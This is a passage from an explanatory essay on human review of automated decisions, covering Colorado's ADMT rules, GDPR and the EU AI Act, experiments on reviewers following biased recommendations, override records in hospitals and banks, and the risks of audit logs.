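When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, includes an example in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores from the employees who interviewed her.

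The candidate can then correct inaccurate data and ask for what the law calls meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also know the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it takes in and the main factors behind its output. Staney reports that the company must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review.

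The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". When the tool is usually right, it may be difficult to tell whether she does. An investigator would have to look at how she handled the few wrong recommendations, or at what she read before agreeing with the correct ones.

Companies have to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), that depends on factors such as the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

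Companies must keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision. The law suggests keeping version numbers and change logs but doesn't mention records of individual overrides. Employers still have a strong reason to keep those records, because an employer that wants to rebut the presumption two years later will need to show what a manager read and how long she had.

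Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be corrected. Enforcement may also start late because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and a court order stops the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion and might not file it.

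### One hiring round under all three laws

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for a job as an analyst. A machine-learning tool scores each CV and ranks the applicants, and the hiring manager interviews the top 20. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a similar procedure as one that may fall under Colorado's law. Ana comes 41st, and the company rejects her without anybody opening her file. Ben comes 15th, and the manager reads his file, interviews him for 45 minutes and turns him down. The company uses the same procedure in Munich and Denver:

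| Law | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in Munich | Article 22 probably applies, because no person considered her application | Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because the manager made a real decision |
| AI Act, in Munich from December 2027 | The company must meet the oversight and logging duties | The same duties apply |
| Colorado law, in Denver | The law applies, and the company has no review to show | The presumption applies, but the company can probably rebut it |

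The manager who interviewed 20 people is "in the loop" for the hiring round, but she had no part in the decision about Ana. The company might argue that the automatic sift was necessary before it could offer anyone a contract. Under the 2018 European guidelines, this may be true when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but it would be harder for the company to argue this with only 300. If the exception did apply, Ana could still ask for a person to reconsider her case.

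Under the AI Act, the company must tell both applicants in Munich that it is using a high-risk system. If the decision significantly affects them, they can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The tool's provider must make it possible to override the tool, and the company must choose a manager with the training and authority to do so. It is unclear whether leaving 280 files unopened counts as effective oversight, and courts haven't yet had the chance to decide.

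In Denver, a successful rebuttal would free the company from sending Ben the 30-day explanation or offering him a second review. This is reasonable if the interview gave him a fair hearing. But the company itself first judges whether its evidence is good enough, and if it decides the tool had no material influence, Ben may never learn enough to object.

The retention periods also differ. If the company rejected both applicants on 1 March 2028, the AI Act would allow it to delete the Munich logs after 1 September 2028, unless another law required it to keep them longer. It would have to keep the Denver records until at least 1 March 2031.

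Suppose instead that the manager had opened Ana's file, noticed that the tool had missed six years of relevant experience under an unusual job title, and invited her to an interview. That informational override would help the company under all three laws. But a record of the manager's time, training and authority would look just as good if she had read the file carefully and invited Ana because they had gone to the same school. These laws mostly assess whether a reviewer was in a position to make a good override, which leaves the bad one to discrimination law.

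### A test of whether reviewers stop discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether experienced professionals correct a biased tool. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The candidates differed in gender and nationality, among other characteristics.

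Participants were about as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Their oversight didn't prevent discrimination when they used the discriminatory AI. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but were still influenced somewhat by their own preferences. The centre doesn't report a similar improvement for nationality in its summary.

An invented example shows how equal rates of agreement can produce this result. Suppose reviewers make 100 choices between a man and a woman who are equally qualified. A biased tool recommends the man 80 times and a fair tool recommends him 50 times:

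| How reviewers respond | Men chosen with the biased tool | Men chosen with the fair tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 80 | 50 |
| Accept 75% of recommendations, whoever they favour | 65 | 50 |
| Accept 80% of those for men and 70% of those for women | 70 | 55 |

In the second row, the reviewers bring the number of men down from 80 to 65 without noticing any discrimination. The number falls only because they disagree with a quarter of the recommendations, most of which favour men. They would weaken the effect of good advice in the same way. In the third row, the reviewers have a slight preference of their own, which adds to the biased tool's effect and makes the fair tool's results unfair.

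Discrimination is also hard to detect one case at a time. A recommendation to hire a well-qualified man over a well-qualified woman looks reasonable, and even a fair tool will make it about half the time. The problem appears only when someone counts the recommendations across many similar pairs. A company could do this itself, much as a hospital could pool hundreds of cases to check whether a diagnostic system had begun to fail. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would miss an obvious error, such as a CV that the tool had misread, but good evidence that a company shouldn't depend on them to find a systematic bias in the tool's output.

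After the experiment, the researchers interviewed some participants and held workshops with them, experts on fair AI and policymakers. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Article 14 would give such people the ability to override, but they may still not know whether their employer wants them to use it. An employer could help by listing some situations in which it expects an override, such as when a candidate has an equivalent foreign qualification that the tool doesn't recognise.

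The choices were hypothetical, so participants would not have to work with the people they hired or lose money on the loans they made. Real recruiters can also interview candidates and ask colleagues for advice, but they have less time per candidate than many experiments allow, and their employer may be measuring how fast they work. These differences could shift the result in either direction. The volunteers who agreed to an interview may also have thought more about fairness than the other participants.

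### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Earlier evidence from real jobs also suggests that managers often do harm when they override hiring recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by their likely job performance. It was a statistical test, not a current AI model. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked.

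The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed in the job about 15% longer. Staying longer was a useful measure of success because turnover in these jobs was high and training was expensive.

To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the lower rating and passed over the one with the higher rating. They then calculated

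exception rate = number of such pairs ÷ largest number possible in that group of applicants.

Suppose six applicants are green and four are yellow, and a manager has four jobs to fill. If she hires three greens and one yellow, she has hired that yellow ahead of the three remaining greens, which makes three pairs. At most, she could have hired all four yellows ahead of all six greens, which would make 24 pairs. Her exception rate is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. Dividing by the maximum stops a manager from looking stubborn just because she had few greens to choose from.

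Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly been using private information to find good applicants the test had underrated, more exceptions should have led to better hires. The researchers also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

The evidence concerns managers' general habits. A manager with a high exception rate may make a few excellent overrides among many poor ones, and these would not show in the average. Locations where managers make many exceptions may also have other problems, such as unpleasant working conditions that drive people away, although the researchers tried to allow for lasting differences between locations. Nobody can observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem again.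 Still, the result resembles what Angelova and colleagues found for most bail judges.

None of these managers had to show that they had considered other evidence, as Colorado's rules now encourage. But they had met the applicants and had plenty of authority to disagree with the test, so they could probably have satisfied much of the three laws' standards for a reviewer.

### The case against relying on oversight

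In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, which is to recognise wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones. Second, the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a system it has reason to doubt and defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision.

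This second problem could arise even if overrides helped a little. Suppose an agency would reject a tool that made 100 serious errors a year, but approves it because caseworkers will check its results. If the caseworkers catch 20 errors, their overrides are useful, but the public still faces 80 errors that rejecting the tool would have prevented. To judge the effect of oversight fairly, evaluators have to consider what the agency would have done without the promise of it.

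Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. This would shift much of the responsibility from the individual caseworker to the institution. Financial regulators have begun to suggest a similar shift.

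The evidence about oversight varies too much by setting to support Green's general rejection of it. Child protection teams in Colorado probably did no harm by departing from a risk score, and the physicians in the sepsis experiment did much better than the AI they were overriding. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since an agency could present this kind of evidence. But he designed it for governments, and it would be slow and expensive for a small employer that wants to use an ordinary CV filter.

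Other legal scholars reply that accuracy is only one purpose of human review. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a person may have in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and being someone whom others can hold responsible. Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge a decision through a fair procedure. On this view, the Uber drivers lost something when the company cut them off without speaking to them, even if every accusation of fraud was true.

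None of the experiments on overrides measures this. A company could measure some of it by finding out how many rejected applicants know they can ask for a review, how long they wait for one, and whether they understand the reasons for the final decision. Contesting a decision can also make it more accurate, because an applicant can supply information that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had. Ana, for example, knows what her unusual job title means, so phoning her might settle the question faster than spending another hour on her CV.

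This reply is stronger for reviews that people request than for routine checks of every recommendation. An applicant gets no hearing when a recruiter spends 40 seconds on her file and clicks "accept", and she may not know the review happened. An employer could automate the first decision and still offer a thorough review to everyone who wants one. The low rate of appeals against insurance denials suggests that few people might use it.

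Accountability can also end up with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. If a recruiter approves a biased shortlist that she had no time to check, the company can still blame her. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that a person's presence can create a false sense of security, and emphasises that organisations must give reviewers the means to intervene effectively.

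Green's demand for evidence is compatible with these other purposes. An employer could keep a right to a human hearing because applicants deserve one, and separately test whether its recruiters notice discrimination. It could show them past applications with recommendations from a deliberately biased tool, as the Joint Research Centre did. If the recruiters followed the biased recommendations as often as fair ones, the employer would need to correct the tool, even if it could prove that every recruiter had the time, information and authority to override it.

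## How override records can become precedent

A hiring manager may override a tool's low ranking of an applicant because the tool missed six years of relevant experience under an unusual job title. Her override helps only that applicant. The next applicant with that title may get a different manager, who accepts the low ranking. The company could prevent this by treating the first decision as a precedent that guides later cases of the same kind.

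Precedent makes similar cases more likely to get the same treatment, whoever reviews them. It also preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. A loan officer may have learned over ten years which lawsuits threaten a borrower's business, and her successor will have to start again unless someone has written it down. Once a reason is in writing, an auditor or a rejected applicant can also point out that it is mistaken, or that it applies equally well to someone the company turned down.

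Bad overrides can become precedent too. One manager's mistaken override affects only the people she reviews, but a rule based on it affects everyone with a similar case. An institution therefore needs stronger evidence to adopt an override as precedent than to allow it in a single case.

### What to record

An override record is the stored account of one override. For the credit card applicant who scored 680 and had missed payments during a long hospital stay, a usable record might look like this:

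| What to record | Example | Can the bank recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the reviewer saw | Score of 680, four missed payments, a letter from the hospital | Often not, because files and credit reports change |
| Model version | 3.2 | Only if the system logged it |
| Recommendation and any confidence shown | Decline, 71% confidence | Only by rerunning the same version on the same data |
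| Decision | Approve, with a limit of $2,000 | Yes, from the account |
| Reason | All four payments fell due during the hospital stay | Only from the reviewer's memory |
| Reviewer and authority | An employee who may approve scores down to 670 | Usually, from staff and policy records |
| Outcome | No missed payments after 18 months | Yes, if the bank can link the account to the override |

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, covers what an institution can't reconstruct after a decision. One contributor, Royce Priem, points out that what a clinician saw, and whether she could still intervene, exist only at the moment of decision. If a dose alert appears after a nurse has already given the drug, the log may look the same as if the alert had come in time. Another contributor, Mototsugu Shiraki, would also record what the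 reviewer was trying to achieve, because "clinical judgment" can justify almost any decision in hindsight. Both argue from experience rather than research, but they identify a real weakness in logs that show only that an override occurred.

Two technical proposals would add details to override records. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes a marker for whether the reviewer refined the AI's decision or replaced it. Without the marker, a loan officer who rewords an approval letter and one who turns it into a refusal would both appear to have edited a draft. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) would store the supporting sources, the jurisdiction and the dates when the decision applied. A lender that operates in several states would need the jurisdiction because an exception lawful in one state may be unlawful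 in another.

The reason for an override is probably the most valuable item in the record, but reviewers often record it badly. In the drug-alert records that Wright and colleagues studied, some reasons were unrelated to the alert. An institution might get better answers by asking one specific question, such as "What do you know that isn't reflected in the score?", and giving reviewers time to answer it.

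### From forty overrides to one rule

Suppose the bank's staff overrode 300 refusals last year. To look for precedents, the bank first groups the overrides by type of case, using the facts, the recommendation and the reason. "Personal hardship" would be too broad a group, because someone who has recovered from an illness is a different risk from someone who has permanently lost income. "Missed payments because of a broken leg" would be too narrow to contain many cases.

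*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes this kind of grouping to find where AI advice and expert practice diverge. A lender might discover, for example, that the AI's advice is unreliable for applicants with a past bankruptcy. Repeated disagreement shows the institution where to investigate, but not whether the AI or the experts are right.

The bank can investigate through blind re-review. Suppose it finds 40 overrides in which all the missed payments fell during a documented hospital stay. It removes the recommendation and the first decision from each file, and mixes in files from other refused applicants so the second reviewers can't guess which are overrides. The second reviewers approve 32 of the 40, or 80%. Approval of four out of five such overrides would also be 80%, but much weaker evidence.

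The Wilson interval shows how much weaker. If *p* is the share upheld and *n* the number re-reviewed, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Overrides re-reviewed | Upheld | Share upheld | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 40 | 32 | 80% | 65–90% |

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, at least half of overrides need to be upheld. With five cases, the true share could easily be lower, so only the 40 cases support a rule. A bank that searches many groups for promising ones also needs to allow for luck. If it examined 20 groups of five overrides, and second reviewers were equally likely to uphold or reject each one, about four groups would have at least four overrides upheld. For a group of 40, the chance of at least 32 being upheld would be less than one in 10,000.

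If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, the threshold for approvals is 83%, so even 32 out of 40 may not be enough. The bank could offer a smaller credit line to limit its losses from defaults, or wait to see how the 40 accounts perform.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for blind spots that both sets of reviewers share. The bank can use the other files in the mix to help judge whether the hospital letter matters. If the second reviewers approve 80% of all refused applicants with similar scores, they may just be more lenient than the model, and the letter may not matter. If they approve only 20% of the others, the letter probably matters. The bank should also check who made the 40 overrides, because if one employee made 35 of them, the results may reflect her skill at choosing applicants.

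A rule would also apply to people whom staff didn't approve. Suppose another 60 applicants had similar hospital letters, but staff accepted the recommendation to refuse them. If second reviewers would have approved most of these applicants, staff had been treating similar people differently, and a rule would help. If the reviewers would have refused most of them, something else distinguished the 40 whom staff approved, such as a return to full-time work. The bank would need to identify that difference before writing the rule, which requires records of the recommendations staff accepted as well as those they overrode.

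The rule might allow a limit of up to $2,000 for applicants who score at least 670, missed payments only during a documented hospital stay, and have paid on time for six months since. When cases vary too much for a rule, the bank could instead write up one decision as a worked case, with its facts and reasons, and let later reviewers judge how similar their case is. Either way, someone has to check the rule or worked case against the law. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* argues that evidence from past cases can help an institution decide what to investigate, but can't displace a binding legal rule.

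Reviewers are more likely to see a precedent if it appears on screen with a matching application than if it is in a long manual. But the on-screen note is itself a kind of recommendation, and reviewers may accept it without checking that it fits. The bank should therefore let them depart from it and record why. If they depart from it in 10 of the next 30 cases, the precedent probably needs revision.

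Finally, the bank should set an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and list events that trigger an earlier review, such as a new model version. If the new model already allows for hospital stays, the old rule would make the same allowance twice and let in applicants who are too risky.

### Hospitals that rewrote their alerts

Hospitals have used override records for years to correct recommendations, mostly from rule-based alerts rather than AI. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student happened to notice that some doctors left furious comments when overriding alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested in *Cranky comments* whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts.

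The researchers took the 120 alert rules that had attracted at least ten comments, read up to 50 comments on each, and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement because they ignored important information in the chart. Together, these made up 27% of all rules that produced an alert during the study. A single alert that contradicted the rule's own logic was enough to count the rule as broken, so some of the broken rules may have worked correctly most of the time.

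One faulty alert warned that a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors objected that there was a recent result. The alert was appearing whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After staff corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops. Staff corrected this rule too, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly.

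The content of the comments was a much better guide to which rules were faulty than how often comments appeared. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only eight of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. The hospital group now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts.

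The Boston team could confirm each fault in the chart or the rule's code, so it didn't have to trust the doctors' judgment. Correcting an alert is therefore much easier than turning a loan officer's opinion of a borrower into a rule.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville reviewed its alerts more systematically. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes a 2020 programme in which 24 participants, mostly clinicians trained to customise the records system, reviewed alerts in ten steps. They looked at when people rejected an alert, read override comments, checked the medical evidence and consulted the people responsible. They tested any change before releasing it, then monitored the results.

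The participants reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They modified 42, turned off ten and left 32 unchanged. Adjusted for changes in the unmodified alerts, the weekly number of alerts fell by about 71,000, or 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic care accounted for more than half of the reduction. McCoy and colleagues measured the number of alerts but did not measure whether patients were safer.

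Overrides can also increase because something outside the alert has changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic and found that 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The investigators found no fault in the alert's logic. The alert was also interrupting bedside nurses, who thought that monitoring isolation was the infection control team's job, so the investigators recommended showing it only to that team. An institution that reviews its precedents only when it updates the model would miss a change of policy like this one.

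A very high override rate doesn't always mean a hospital should turn an alert off. Nurses at Mayo Clinic overrode 98% of alerts about patients who might be suicidal. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that the alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, instead of the reason for the current admission. Correcting the trigger would preserve a warning that could save a life. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues similarly found limited opportunities to remove such alerts safely and questioned some of the reasons people gave for suppressing them.

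Other figures are projections. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommends making 14 refinements and turning off four alerts, which would remove an estimated 32% of irrelevant alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* tested a machine-learning method at Vanderbilt that analyzes users' responses to learn when an alert is unhelpful, then suggests changes to the alert's rule. The suggestions that experts approved could have prevented 9.3% of alerts. The suggestions came from 2019 data, and some matched changes that the hospital's reviewers later identified by hand, which suggests that the method finds real problems.

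Some evidence suggests that better-targeted alerts change treatment. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which intensive care doctors got alerts only for highly relevant drug interactions. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, who received 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations because of the tailored alerts. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. But the hospitals selected the alerts by clinical relevance, so the trial doesn't show that override records are a good way to choose them.

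The hospital projects show that override comments can help staff find and fix faulty rules. For courts, banks and child protection agencies, the claim that override records become useful precedent is still supported only by argument. To test it, an institution would have to measure whether reviewers who can see the precedents make better decisions than reviewers who can't.

### Retraining the model on overrides

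An institution can also use override records to retrain the model, so that it recommends what reviewers would have chosen. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI used in treating chronic diseases such as heart failure. Each override shows that a clinician preferred one treatment to another, the same kind of comparison developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. Clinicians also see these patients for months or years, so the records can include what happened after each decision.

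Retraining works badly if the model treats every override as evidence that its recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for overriding, which call for different responses:

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Had private information | The patient says she isn't taking her medicine | The information the system collects |
| Disagreed on the same facts | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The model's recommendations |
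| Lacked time, staff or tools | No time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing in the model |
| Had to follow a local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's knowledge of local rules |
| Lacked skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | Support for the clinician |

Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start a helpful heart drug because they have never prescribed it. A model that simply learns from their choices will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Fewer clinicians would then override the model, so it would appear to have improved even though patients were missing out on a helpful drug.

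Their proposed solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. In simplified form,

chance of preferring the better treatment = σ(β × difference in value), where β = β₀ + β₁ × skill.

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ determine how much it affects the clinician's preference. In an invented example with β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 2 and a difference in value of 1, the most skilled clinician would prefer the better treatment 92% of the time and the least skilled 62% of the time. The most skilled clinician's override is therefore much stronger evidence about which treatment is better.

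The system has to infer from patterns in the data who is skilled and why they overrode a recommendation. This is difficult, and it could misclassify a clinician who correctly objects to a bad recommendation as unskilled. Seniority may not help identify skill, since experience didn't predict which bail judges made good decisions. Singh and colleagues developed the method while working with a live health care service, but say that tests of its predictions are still under way.

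The reasons clinicians give for overriding recommendations can prevent some mistakes when a model is trained on those overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 88% of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were mostly postponing a decision, so it would be a mistake to train a model to treat these overrides as evidence that treatment was wrong.

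### Past cases as a guide

An institution could build a searchable library of past cases instead of changing the model. This resembles case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and adapting their solutions. The sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested already works similarly, basing its recommendation on the 100 most similar patients. A loan officer might see the five most similar past applications, what earlier officers decided and why, and whether the borrowers repaid.

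A library of past decisions is useful as precedent only if it matches cases on the facts that matter. Two applicants may look almost identical on 20 recorded variables, but only one has a letter from a hospital. If the letter is recorded in a comment that can't be searched, the search program may offer the wrong case as precedent. The library also needs cases in which reviewers accepted the AI's recommendation. If it contained only overrides, every similar case would seem to support another override.

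Past cases could also help a system choose which decisions to send to a human reviewer. If the records show that reviewers improve on the model for applicants with unusual medical histories but not for applicants with several recent loans, the bank could send only the first group for review. The bank would need reliable outcomes for both groups, because a system that learned only from override rates would send reviewers the cases they override most often, even if those overrides didn't improve decisions.

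*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies a related idea to the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Its models turn historical decisions into readable rules, which might combine the quality of the kidney with the patient's age. An AI auditor then compares each recommendation with published medical research. It can provisionally keep the recommendation, suggest considering the opposite, or flag it for further review when the evidence is insufficient. Under this design, a practice doesn't become the model's advice just because doctors have followed it for years. But there may be little published research on rare combinations of facts, and a reviewer's private information often matters most in those cases.

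### How a bad override becomes a bad rule

If most of the overrides in a group are wrong, as they seem to have been for most bail judges, treating them as precedent will spread the error. For example, if only 40 of every 100 overrides are correct and the institution turns them into a rule that covers 1,000 similar cases a year, the rule will add a net 200 errors a year. Reviewers will rarely need to override the new recommendations, because these will match what they would have done. Managers may take the low override rate as proof that the change worked.

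The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Human review*, its guidance for organisations that use AI, that inappropriate actions by reviewers may corrupt the system and introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise". The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, test the review process on a sample of decisions, and have a way to re-review or overturn decisions if, for example, a reviewer has acted improperly.

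An organisation has to know which rules depend on a rogue reviewer's decisions to undo her influence. Suppose a recruiter spent two years favouring graduates of her old university, and 25 of the 40 overrides behind a hiring rule were hers. If the rule lists the records that support it, the company can remove those 25 and see whether the other 15 still justify the rule. If the company has retrained its model on her decisions, it may have to retrain the model without them. The override records can also become evidence against the company in a lawsuit.

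Some bad precedents are almost impossible to detect because the bank observes repayment only for applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. If a rule wrongly approves a group of applicants, the bank will eventually see them default. If a rule wrongly refuses them, the bank gets no such evidence, and neither does a later model trained on its own customers. Rules that lead to refusals therefore need closer checks than those that lead to approvals, such as earlier expiry dates or a small random sample of applicants whom the bank approves despite the rule.

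The bank could also test the precedent by hiding it from reviewers in a random tenth of matching cases. It could then compare repayment and refusals between the two groups, and have second reviewers decide a sample from both without knowing which group each case came from. The bank could learn from this whether the precedent was improving decisions or only making them more uniform.

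## What risks audit logs create

A hospital that wants to learn from its overrides has to store them, usually in an audit log, the time-stamped record of what a system produced and what people did with it. One line of the log might look like this:

| Reviewer | Alert shown | Answered | Recommendation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr 214 | 16:52:03 | 16:52:09 | Lower the dose because of weak kidneys | Rejected | Will monitor |

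Suppose an audit log shows that a doctor rejected an AI warning in six seconds and gave as her reason that she would check the patient's kidney function. A regulator can confirm from this entry that she received the recommendation and was able to reject it. With thousands of such entries, the regulator can also find wards that reject far more recommendations than others. But if the patient's kidneys later fail, his lawyer can use the entry to argue that she dismissed the warning in six seconds and promised a check. If nobody then ordered a blood test, her stated reason makes her look worse than if she had given none.

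From the audit log, the patient can learn that software flagged his dose, which he may not have been told, and ask what monitoring he was supposed to get. The doctor's manager can see that this was her 31st rejection that shift and compare her speed with her colleagues'.

Anyone reading an audit log might misjudge a clinician who responded to an alert in six seconds. She may have studied the patient's kidney results ten minutes before the alert appeared and chosen the dose with them in mind, in which case six seconds was enough.

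### A click doesn't show that anyone looked

The log entry proves only that someone using Dr 214's login clicked a button, but an institution may still offer it as proof of careful review. In the Uber case, the appeal court couldn't have determined from a log with two approvals beside every driver's name whether the employees were qualified to judge.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because one is present. In his own research, people who got direct answers from a system tended to rely on it more over time, which made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures. If the same thing happened in a hospital, the log might look as reassuring as before, because it would still show a decision and a name for every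 case.

The hospital could compare the alert log with its record of who opened which page. If the doctor opened the kidney results that afternoon, the hospital has better evidence that she considered them. But she could have opened the page without reading it, so a stronger check is to plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors catch. A bank could do the same with its alerts.

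### When only a rejection needs a reason

A log can also change the decisions it records if accepting a recommendation takes more or less work to log than rejecting it. Campaigners make this complaint about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool used by the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. A staff member then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

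According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain rejecting the tool's recommendations but not accepting them. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with large backlogs from accepting recommendations uncritically.

The rule on explanations clearly makes it easier to accept a recommendation. The effect of the longer period for changing a rejection is less clear. It could give managers more time to press for an acceptance, or reassure an official that she can correct a mistaken rejection.

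In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the 94-page complaint accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage acceptance. The complaint also covers a second tool, which recommends whether migrants on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office used that tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

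In an earlier dispute over the documents, the Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in a separate casework system. The Home Office also said that the tool recommends which cases to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

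The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepts the Home Office's account, but the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not how carefully officials review recommendations. The Home Office also checks a random sample of its data and rules every year. As it describes them, those checks could find a faulty rule, but they wouldn't necessarily find an official who accepts every recommendation.

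The dispute continued in 2026, when the campaign group Open Rights Group named IPIC in a report on AI in immigration. The Home Office responded that AI doesn't replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises Guardian coverage. Figures on how often officials accept sound and unsound recommendations would be more useful than either side's description of the tool. If officials accept 95% of sound recommendations and 90% of unsound ones, they are barely reviewing them, but if they accept only 20% of the unsound ones, the extra work of rejecting a recommendation isn't stopping them.

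### Asking for reasons both ways

One remedy is to require a reason for every decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with students on a data science course at a US university. Each student drafted a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. The researchers had instructed it to make four of them flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. A randomly chosen half of the 129 students in the main comparison had to write a reason for each acceptance and rejection:

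| | No reasons | Reasons for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

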